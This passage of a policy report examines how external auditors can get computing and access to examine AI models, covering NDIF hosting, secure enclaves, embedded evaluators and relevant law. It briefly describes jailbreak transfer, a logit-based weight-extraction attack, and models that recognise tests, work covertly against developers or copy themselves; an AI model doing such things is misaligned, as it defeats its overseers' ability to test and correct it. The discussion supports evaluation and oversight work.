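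### The matching jobs in AI evaluation

| Job at a light source | Matching job in AI evaluation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Align the beam | Load a large model and keep it running | The wrong settings make the model seem weaker |
| Set up the detectors | Capture activations | The auditor saves the wrong layer, or fills the available storage |
| Get good data from a difficult sample | Get the model to show its full ability | A dangerous ability stays hidden |
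| Tell a signal from an equipment fault | Check whether a failed test is a software fault | A crash looks like inability or a refusal |
| Run samples sent by post | Run a test that an outside group has written | The group gets a score but no transcripts |

It is easy to make mistakes when loading a model. Each chat model requires special markers around the user's words, and an auditor who leaves them out may get worse answers without any error message. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory can also change the model's behaviour slightly. Staff who serve the same model every day would probably catch such mistakes sooner than an auditor using it for the first time.

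Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. It involves giving the model suitable tools and instructions, trying several agent scaffolds, and sometimes fine-tuning it. Software faults during elicitation make the model look less capable than it is. If a model can complete a dangerous task in 30 percent of attempts when its tools work, but the tools fail early in 40 percent of attempts, the auditor will record a success rate of 18 percent.

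Faults also weaken searches for rare misbehaviour. If a fifth of an auditor's 3,000 runs crash early, only 2,400 count, and the chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour rises from 5 to 9 percent. Staff could reduce both errors by reading a sample of failed runs and repeating those that failed because of the software.

The posted-sample service would suit groups that know a subject well but have no engineers. A team of biologists could write a test of whether a model helps with dangerous experiments, and facility staff could run it. Kenya's and Singapore's institutes divided the work similarly in the joint test of agents. An auditing facility should return the full transcripts and let the group ask for a rerun, much as a light source returns raw data.

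### How a request travels through NDIF

A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops NDIF, and the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois supplies the processors. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NDIF's design. Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, the software most of them already use to build and run neural networks.

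One of their examples uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The researcher gives it the words "The truth is the" and sets the activations of three neurons to 10. This makes the model reverse its answer, for instance by producing "lie" instead of "truth". On NDIF, the experiment would go through these steps:

1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model, which lists its parts and their sizes but contains no weights. The model's provider controls this download, so only people the provider has authorised can use the model.
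2. The researcher writes the experiment in ordinary PyTorch. One line changes the neurons and another asks to save the output. NNsight records these operations without running them.
3. NNsight turns the record into an intervention graph, a description of what to read or change and at which point in the model. It sends this to NDIF as a text file.
4. NDIF puts the request in a queue, then passes it to the processors that already hold the model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each one gets the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.
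5. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the marked points.
6. The researcher's computer collects the values marked for saving. NDIF discards the other intermediate values as soon as nothing else needs them.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define the intervention graph mathematically. A normal run of the model is a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A is the set of operations, and E is the set of arrows between them. An experiment adds a smaller graph C′ = (V′, A′, E′) and two kinds of connecting arrow:

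- Getters, 𝒢 ⊆ V × A′, take values from the model into the researcher's operations.
- Setters, 𝒮 ⊆ V′ × A, put the researcher's results back into the model.

The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher cannot use the output of layer 40 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 10 runs first.

Activation patching, a common way to find where a model stores a piece of information, uses both getters and setters. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the first prompt is a question about which city the Colosseum is in, and the second is the same question about the Louvre. A getter reads the activations for "Colosseum" at one layer, and a setter substitutes them for the activations for "Louvre". The model then answers the second question with "Rome" instead of "Paris", which suggests that those activations carry information about the landmark or its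 location.

Setters change the current run but not the stored weights, so the next researcher gets the original model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers run any code on a hosted model. This makes sharing one copy unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate one.

Returning only the saved values also avoids large downloads. With a model the size of Kimi K2, the activations for a 1,000-token prompt take up about 870 megabytes. Downloading them would take about 15 seconds at 60 megabytes a second, roughly the network speed in one of the NNsight tests. If the researcher only wants to know how much a change affected one answer, NDIF can calculate that on its own machines and return a single number.

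### Why sharing a loaded copy is cheaper

On an ordinary supercomputer or rented server, each researcher has exclusive use of some processors and loads a separate copy of the model. Those processors sit idle while the researcher reads results or writes the next experiment.

Suppose 20 auditors are studying Kimi K2, which needs two servers that together cost $40 an hour. Each auditor sends 24 requests an hour, and each request takes three seconds. If each auditor ran a separate copy, they would pay a total of $800 an hour for machines that are busy 2 percent of the time. Sharing one copy would reduce the total to $40 an hour, or $2 each, and the machines would be busy 40 percent of the time. Over 20 eight-hour working days, the total would fall from $128,000 to $6,400.

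Sharing means that auditors sometimes have to wait. If requests arrive at random and all take the same time s, the average wait is

wait = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the fraction of time the machines are busy. For 20 auditors, ρ is 0.4 and the average wait is one second. For 45 auditors, ρ is 0.9 and the wait is 13.5 seconds, while the cost falls only from $2 to 89 cents each. A host should therefore probably add a second copy well before the first is fully busy.

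Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 users sharing Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. Their system processed requests one at a time. They planned to combine several users' requests in a single pass through the model, which would be more efficient because the processors would not have to fetch the same weights from memory for each user.

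Sharing saves much less on long automated tests. Running an agent 3,000 times on Kimi K2 would take about 4,800 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate, which would occupy the two servers for 300 hours. If all 20 auditors ran a test of this size, one shared copy would need 250 days to complete them. The auditors would save some loading time and engineering work, but would still need almost as many GPU-hours in total as if each hosted its own copy.

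### Speed, and the models researchers study

The speed tests compared NDIF with running NNsight on a machine reserved for one user. The patching test used a batch of 32 examples.

| Task | Reserved machine | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Prepare Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Patch activations in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 seconds | 1.00 seconds |
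| Patch activations in Llama 3.1 70B | 1.99 seconds | 2.37 seconds |

NDIF is quicker to start because the model is already in memory, but each experiment takes slightly longer because the request has to travel over a network. A researcher with a reserved machine would make up the time lost to loading after about 114 patching runs on the 70B model and about eight on the 8B model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe remote execution as faster for models of 3 billion parameters and more, but this is true only if loading time is included. Patching alone was slower on NDIF at every size they report.

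The speed advantage is thus modest for a long session. Researchers benefit more from not having to obtain the processors or learn to split a model between them. These tests also left out the hours a researcher may wait for a reserved machine on a busy supercomputer, and including them would favour NDIF.

NDIF was about as fast as Petals, a system in which volunteers each host part of a model, at ordinary text processing. It was much faster at patching because it changes activations in place, while Petals has to send them to the researcher's computer and back.

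Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also recorded the largest model studied in each of 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models, taken from the references of a 2024 survey. Among papers since February 2023, 60.6 percent used only models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25 percent. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

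They think engineering and infrastructure explain part of this gap, since better open-weight models were available. That seems likely, but researchers also have good reasons to choose small models. A small model is easier to understand, allows more experiments for the same money, and makes results easier to compare with earlier work. The survey does not separate these reasons, so it can't show how many researchers would move to larger models if hosting were free. It also ends in 2024, before NDIF was widely available.

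### NDIF's present capacity

In June 2026, NDIF listed 32 GPUs, with eight H200s in one server and four A40s in each of six others. It kept Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot", meaning ready for immediate use. Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 were "warm", which presumably means NDIF loads them on request.

The H200 server has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory. Llama 405B needs about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek R1 needs about 0.7 terabytes at one byte per parameter. The server can hold either model but not both, so its users can't all share one permanently loaded large model.

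The best open-weight models have since outgrown it. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* (July 2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Moonshot released the weights at half a byte per parameter, and they still take up 1.4 terabytes. In November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model in the world by number of parameters. NVIDIA's *Models* catalogue puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which makes it about four and a half times as large as DeepSeek R1.

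This gap matters to auditors because open-weight models are improving quickly. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found that Kimi K3 scored higher than the earlier Kimi K2.6 across nine evaluations while using 21 percent fewer output tokens. DeepSeek R1 was released in January 2025 and Llama 405B the previous summer.

NDIF could afford to catch up. Hosting Kimi K3 would take three servers with eight H100s each and cost about $526,000 a year at the rate used here. NSF announced a four-year, $9 million grant for NDIF, which averages $2.25 million a year, so Kimi K3 would use nearly a quarter of a year's funding. The grant also has to pay for software, staff and training. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows that the government had committed $6.19 million by August 2025 and that the award runs until April 2028.

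Getting access to NDIF is simpler than applying for time on a telescope or supercomputer. Researchers create an account and get a free key without review by a scientific panel. An exception was NDIF's first offering of Llama 405B, a pilot that required an application by the end of December 2024. NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the hosted service to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, but anyone anywhere can use NNsight on their own machines.

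NDIF offers users less personal help than a light source does. It lists five professors and four engineering and outreach staff, who support an online community of more than 1,200 people. They run workshops and publish tutorials, but they don't stay overnight to help a user whose experiment has failed. Researchers have still published more than 110 papers using NDIF or NNsight.

Other public services host larger models but give less access to the models' internals. The National Research Platform, a shared network of university computers, was testing a trillion-parameter Kimi model in May 2026, according to NRP's *Available Models*. Users reach it through an interface like OpenAI's API, which returns text but not activations. Argonne National Laboratory, home of the Aurora supercomputer, also began hosting open-weight models for scientists in 2026, as Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance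 computing-backed AI research service* (2026) reports. An auditor could use services like these for behavioural tests and NDIF for work on internals, but would often be studying a different model on each.

### A European trial

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to copy NDIF in Germany. The team set up a server with eight GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences and offered free access for about six weeks. They chose 16 of 29 applicants, partly based on whether the proposed experiments would run on their equipment.

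The team gave these researchers tutorial notebooks, including two complete worked examples, and asked for feedback halfway through. Use grew from a few requests in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June. Participants rated getting started and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5 on average. The trial had no comparison group without the tutorials, and the participants were already experts, so it doesn't show how much the help contributed.

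The technical problems in this case show why a shared hosting service needs engineers. Models sometimes froze, and some that ran across several GPUs crashed. Downloading activations took a long time. The software also could not put two models on one GPU, so GPT-2 small took up one of the eight GPUs by itself, though its weights fill less than 1 percent of a GPU's memory.

Heithoff and colleagues also tried to run the system on a university supercomputer. The supercomputer started programs on a schedule and stopped them after a fixed time, but a shared model has to be available whenever someone sends a request. Security rules also prevented the team from using NDIF's standard installation. A grant of hours on an ordinary supercomputer may therefore be a poor way to host a shared model, even if the hours are sufficient.

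### Staff influence and confidentiality

Staff who help with an audit can influence its results. They may recommend the methods they know best, or put more effort into one model than another. If they spend 40 hours getting the best performance out of one company's model and 10 hours on a rival's, the first may look more dangerous only because they spent more time on it. A facility could set the same number of hours for each model in a comparison and publish a record of the advice its staff gave.

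Equipment also influences which questions researchers study. The European trial had to choose experiments that fitted its server, which is sensible for a short pilot. But if an auditing facility always does this, nobody will study the questions its machines handle badly. The pool should record the proposals it rejects for technical reasons and use them to decide what to buy next.

Staff at light sources often become co-authors of papers they help with. In an audit, it would be better to credit facility staff for their contribution without giving them a say over the conclusions. There also need to be limits on what staff may borrow from auditors for their own research, since an engineer who has seen an auditor's unpublished test could easily use the idea first.

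The host receives a researcher's prompts and the intervention graph, which contains the researcher's operations, so staff could work out what an auditor is looking for. This is much less serious when a university hosts an open-weight model than when a developer hosts its own model. Even a university, though, needs a rule that staff open a request only to fix a fault, and a log of each time they do so.

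Other users may also learn what an auditor has sent. To save time, many servers store their computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. An unusually fast reply can therefore reveal that somebody else has already sent that text. For users who don't want to share stored computation, NRP recommends a setting that keeps theirs separate. Auditors with secret test prompts should use such a setting, though they lose some of the time saved by sharing.

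### Fine-tuning

A researcher can make small changes to a model while sharing a loaded copy with other users. NNsight lets a researcher train an adapter on NDIF's machines. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the adapter for a single layer of Llama 3.1 70B has about 65,000 parameters, roughly a millionth as many as the model. NDIF applies the adapter only during that researcher's runs, so everyone else still gets the original model.

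However, training takes much longer than a typical experiment. NNsight can send a whole training loop as one request, and if a server handles requests one at a time, an hour of training makes everyone else wait an hour. A host would have to interrupt long jobs or keep a separate copy of the model for them, which reduces the benefit of sharing.

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights requires a private copy of the model, because the result is a different model. For Kimi K2, fine-tuning would take about 256 H100s, eight times as many GPUs as NDIF has. A facility could schedule these jobs in exclusive blocks of time, as light sources do, and keep its shared copies for smaller experiments.

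### Whether open-weight findings carry over

NDIF can host only models whose weights are available to it, so its value for auditing closed models depends on how much they resemble open ones. Most large language models have broadly similar designs and learn from similar text, and some findings carry over from open models to closed ones. In 2023, researchers used open-weight models to find strings of odd text that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2.

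An auditor could have learned from the open models that such attacks were possible, but not how often they would work on a particular closed model. Results vary even among open models. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, extra transcripts could partly replace activations on Mistral but were a poor substitute on Qwen. An auditor has no good reason to expect a closed model's results to fall between the two.

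Differences in model design also affect whether a tool works. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 uses a form of attention that keeps a running summary of earlier text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. A tool that examines which earlier words a model attends to would need changes to work on those layers. Closed developers rarely publish such details, so an auditor can't know in advance whether a tool will work on a closed model. Closed products also have safety filters and hidden instructions that a copy of an open model lacks.

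Finding no problem in open-weight models is the result least likely to apply to closed ones. Even if no open-weight model hides its objectives in a test, a closed model trained in another way still might. Finding a model that does is more useful, because auditors of closed models learn what to look for and developers have a reason to check.

Hosted open-weight models are also good for practice. An auditor with only a week or so before a release can't spare a day to fix its own software. It could first run the whole test on an open model, including one deliberately given the fault the test looks for. This would reveal broken tools, show how often the test misses a known problem, and give a reasonable estimate of how much computing it needs. NNsight already lets researchers develop an experiment on a small model and run nearly the same code on a large one. Its developers think companies could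 offer the same access to closed models without giving up the weights. Until a company does, the auditor will have to rewrite much of the code for whatever interface the company provides.

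## Where closed weights could be examined, and who could require it

An evaluator with a grant of computing time cannot use it to test a closed model until the developer provides access to the weights, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. An astronomer with telescope time needs no such permission to observe a star. The developer has spent heavily on the weights and keeps them secret. If someone stole them, the developer could lose its lead over competitors, and the thief could remove the model's safety training and use the model to attack computer systems or help design weapons.

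The developer can let an evaluator examine a model without handing over the weights. The evaluator can send requests to the developer's servers or work in the developer's offices. It could also use a copy of the model that a neutral organisation or a government keeps secure.

### What an evaluator could leak

Drawing on three workshops and 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues rated how much different kinds of access would help an attacker. They rated the risk of theft as high when an evaluator can read the weights, because the evaluator could then copy them. They gave the ability to change a model's internals high ratings for tampering, bypassing safety measures and real-world misuse. Ordinary queries received a high rating only for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training.

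Even queries can reveal part of a model if the evaluator sees all the logits. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d numbers, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token the model can produce:

z = Wh

Here z is the list of logits and d is the model's width. If an attacker collects z for more than d prompts, each further list is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and the attacker can work out d from when this starts. The attacker can also use these lists to recover W, up to a change of coordinates. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a version of this attack to extract the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer holds only about a thousandth of the weights in Kimi K2, so the attack is far from stealing a whole model, but it shows why developers are careful with logits.

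Distillation, or training a new model to imitate another model's answers, is a more serious risk. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. An evaluator with a large enough budget to search for rare faults could also collect many training examples. Hurel and colleagues suggest limiting API use, reviewing query patterns, and banning this kind of data collection by contract. Developers should try the last two measures first, because only a limit on API use would directly weaken many audits.

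These ratings are the judgements of workshop participants, and Google supported the project. Most of the report's examples of past harm don't involve evaluators at all. In the closest case, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against sending copies to evaluators' own machines, but weak evidence against letting them work on guarded machines.

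Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some of their test questions private, and argue that any arrangement should protect both parties. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise look for safeguards in remote evaluation that would protect evaluators as well as the developer's data. The controls that Hurel and colleagues list are mostly meant to protect the developer.

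### Four places to examine a closed model

| Setting | Who holds the weights | Who runs the machines | What the evaluator can do | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote requests | The developer | The developer | Whatever the interface allows, from plain queries to changing activations | The evaluator's tests; the model's abilities, through distillation |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The developer | Use internal models, records and tools, and talk to staff | Trade secrets; the evaluator's plans |
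| Neutral secure enclave | An independent operator, under guard | The operator | Run any approved experiment and take out checked results | The weights, if security fails |
| Government site | A government | The government | The same, and tests that use classified information | The weights; the government might also use the model for its own purposes |

Auditors usually examine closed models by sending requests to them remotely. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. Remote access could also let auditors change a model's activations, as NDIF already lets researchers do with open-weight models. But the developer would still set the rate limit and receive every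 test prompt.

### Lessons from confidential statistics

Governments have a similar problem with tax, health and census records, which are valuable for research but would harm people if they leaked. Many statistical offices let researchers study these records in secure research centres. The UK's Office for National Statistics, for example, works roughly like this:

1. Researchers take training and apply for accreditation.
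2. A panel decides whether each project is lawful and in the public interest.
3. The researchers analyse the data on the office's own systems, from an approved place, and can't download the records.
4. Staff check every result before releasing it. They might hold back a table if one of its cells describes fewer than ten people, since a reader could perhaps identify someone.

In the United States, researchers who use the Census Bureau's confidential data swear a lifelong oath and can go to prison for up to five years if they disclose the data.

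An enclave for closed models could adopt most of this. The developer would put an encrypted copy of the weights on the enclave's machines, and an approved evaluator could run experiments on it without being able to remove the weights. Because weights are so large, limiting how much data can leave would protect them well. A thief could copy Kimi K2's weights over a gigabit connection in under two and a half hours, but it would take 285 years if the enclave released at most 10 megabytes a day.

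The same limit would also slow the export of an auditor's transcripts. If an auditor ran an agent 3,000 times and each transcript was 200,000 tokens long, the text would total about 2.4 gigabytes and take 240 days to export. The auditor would have to analyse the transcripts inside the enclave and take out only counts, short extracts and conclusions. Because auditors now use other AI models to read transcripts, tighter security would require the enclave to have enough processors to run those models as well as the one under examination.

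A trusted execution environment could add further protection. This is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the people who run the machine can't read it. It can also produce a signed statement of which program and files it has loaded. Nvidia's H100 supports this. An auditor could use the signed statement to check that it was testing the same weights throughout, which is impossible when the developer's servers only return answers. To check that customers received those weights too, the auditor would need a matching statement from the servers customers use. Researchers have broken into several such environments, so the machine would still need guards, locks and careful staff.

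Checking outputs would be harder than in statistics. A statistician can apply written rules to a table, but a few lines of transcript might reveal a trade secret or explain how to make a weapon, and only a specialist would notice. The enclave's own staff should check results against a list of forbidden content that everyone agreed to in advance. The developer shouldn't do the checking because it has a stake in what the study concludes, which a statistical office seldom has when researchers use its records.

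Hosting costs would be manageable at first. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs three servers, which together cost about $526,000 a year. Keeping ten closed models of that size loaded would cost about $5.3 million a year, excluding security and the extra processors that long tests require. Each new version would need another secure transfer, though, so an enclave would suit finished models better than the many checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) that a developer produces during training.

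The largest obstacle is that developers have little reason to store their weights, their most valuable secret, at a facility someone else runs. Statistical offices share their records because the law allows it and because serving research is part of their job. An AI enclave probably wouldn't receive its first closed frontier model until a law required it or large customers pressed for it.

### Government sites

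Developers have sometimes trusted a government with their weights. In 2025, OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for research on nuclear weapons and other security matters. OpenAI gained an important customer. An audit offers a developer less, but the case shows that a frontier company will let weights leave its own machines if it trusts the destination and sees a benefit.

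A government site is the natural place for tests that involve secret information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outsiders may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers can lack the data or expertise. Checking whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, for example, requires someone who knows which of its answers are right. The public supercomputer centres that run INCITE do not allow the information needed for this check onto their machines.

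Governments already test many models. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But according to IAPS, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, still lacks the time and access for rigorous tests, as do Apollo Research and METR. Government testers evidently aren't guaranteed good access when their agreements with developers are voluntary.

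Independent groups would face further limits at a government site. Officials might admit only their own citizens or people with security clearance, and might keep the results secret. Security agencies could also want to use a flaw that an evaluator found. Hurel and colleagues left government evaluators out of their study, so their ratings don't cover these risks. A government site would be poorly suited to audits whose main purpose is to inform the public, unless a law protected the right to publish.

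### The case for embedding evaluators

Embedding evaluators avoids moving the weights at all. It also gives them evidence that no copy of a finished model contains. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It gives three reasons for going further:

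- Some of the worst harm could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A model might start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company as well as the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every agent and what staff do after an alarm.
- Models can recognise tests and behave better during them.

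The second reason is the strongest argument for working inside the company, because even an evaluator with a perfect copy of the weights and unlimited computing would not learn whether anyone reads the alarms. The third is weaker, because an enclave could also let evaluators suppress a model's recognition of tests. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it stood to gain from it, but the Hugging Face incident supports the first reason.

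### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside teams lasting, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

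*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six-member METR team works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. The team has roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in certain categories.

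Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the company's part of the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

Amodei compared the plan to banking, where government examiners sometimes work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some developers' employees. METR discloses these ties itself. Most importantly, Anthropic can withdraw all of METR's authority whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

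That last objection is correct, and it applies to every evaluator who works by invitation. The flat "no" goes too far, because METR has since published conclusions that Anthropic probably did not welcome. METR's work can be a useful check even though readers have no guarantee that it could continue if it became really damaging.

Auditors need skill as well as access. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reported. Tests inside a company are particularly hard to repeat because other scientists can't obtain the same checkpoints or records.

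### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-like access on 12 September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
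- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training rewards successful attempts.) METR can query checkpoints from the run, read records of training, and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. A second assessment will test OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
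- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internals of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it informs the public less than the other three projects do.

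Apollo Research has to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Checking the third claim takes a lot of computing, even for embedded evaluators. Suppose OpenAI's staff had run 10 million agent sessions and a model had attempted subversion in ten of them. An evaluator who searched a random tenth of the records would have a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. If each session were 200,000 tokens long, that search would cost about $1 million at $5 per million tokens, and searching every record would cost $10 million.

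Better search methods could greatly reduce this, for instance by using a small model to pick out suspicious sessions for a stronger one to read. The evaluator would then have to show that the small model didn't miss the most subtle attempts.

The terms are stricter than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

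Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee with serious doubts about a safety test may not want to raise them in a conversation that management has to know about.

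OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible groups but finds that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December there was concern that the limits on the largest project might leave Apollo Research without a definitive finding on either of its main questions.

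A reasonable main test of the pilot would be whether OpenAI widens access when an assessor explains what is missing. An inconclusive result could still be informative if Apollo Research can say exactly which records it asked for and did not get.

### Who gets computing through embedding

Embedding probably solves much of the computing shortage for the few who are chosen. OpenAI said it would give Apollo Research "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". Neither company has published an amount, but the spending of OpenAI's own staff gives a rough idea. Six people working for 85 days would use about $1.2 million of AI at list prices if each used $2,400 a day, the figure for OpenAI's median researcher. At $7,000 a day, the lower estimate for the investigators in August, they would use about $3.6 million.

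That is between 49 and 143 times the value of a full award from the UK's Gateway programme. The developer also already has the models loaded, so embedded evaluators don't have to find hundreds of connected processors or wait for a committee. They may still have to compete with the developer's researchers for the busiest machines, so a good agreement would guarantee them a minimum share.

Embedding does nothing for other evaluators. A developer has to find desks and supervisors for each embedded team, and will prefer groups it knows. A university group in Nairobi, or a doctoral student with a clever test for one kind of deception, is unlikely to be invited. These evaluators will still depend on small grants and API credits, and embedding could make their position worse if developers decided that hosting a few teams fulfilled their duty to outsiders.

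Embedded teams could use some of their computing to run tests written by outside groups, much as light sources measure samples sent by post. If Apollo Research set aside a tenth of $1.2 million in computing for this, the $120,000 would pay for about 21 searches of 3,000 runs each, at the average price per run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The outside groups would get counts and checked extracts, and wouldn't need desks or laptops at OpenAI. The embedded team would have less time for its own work, so the developer ought to pay for an engineer to run the service.

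### What the law requires

The European Commission has the strongest legal power over closed models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the provider is complying with the law, if documents alone are not enough, or to investigate risks large enough to affect the whole European Union. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to punish refusal with a fine of up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

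The Commission holds this right, and an evaluator benefits only if the Commission appoints it. Article 92 also has no provision on computing. A developer that provides an API has to supply some computing to run the model, but it could formally comply with an endpoint too slow for 3,000 long runs. In each request, the Commission should therefore state the number of runs, the minimum speed and the period.

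Europe has more than enough processors to run a model if the Commission ever obtains a copy of its weights. JUPITER, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 suitable chips, and a model the size of Kimi K3 needs 24. It is much less certain that "technical means" could include handing over the weights, and a developer would probably fight such a request in court.

The Act also exempts most research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so the Commission might have had trouble using Article 92 to examine it. Apollo Research thinks embedding matters most before release.

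The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about what evaluators need. Companies that sign it agree to give independent outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. The resources it lists for evaluation teams include a computing budget large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. For monitoring after release, signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, through an API, on the company's premises or on hardware the company provides.

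This comes closer than anything else in these texts to a duty to supply computing, but it leaves a lot open. Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and it doesn't define an "adequate" budget either. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that signs still chooses its evaluators, and may release a model without using them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could make the Code much more useful by publishing examples of adequate budgets in runs and GPU-hours.

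California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators, and to report serious incidents to the state. The law does not give evaluators a right of access. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law.

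A separate part of SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research on safe and fair AI. The plan depends on the legislature funding it. If California builds CalCompute, auditors could use it to examine open-weight models, but the law wouldn't require any developer to put a closed model there. SB 53 also imposes a transparency duty on companies, but doesn't connect that duty to CalCompute.

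| Text | Who has a right of access | Duty to supply computing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Not mentioned, though API access requires some |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators chosen by companies that signed | An "adequate" budget, with no amount |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | None for developers; a plan for a public cluster |

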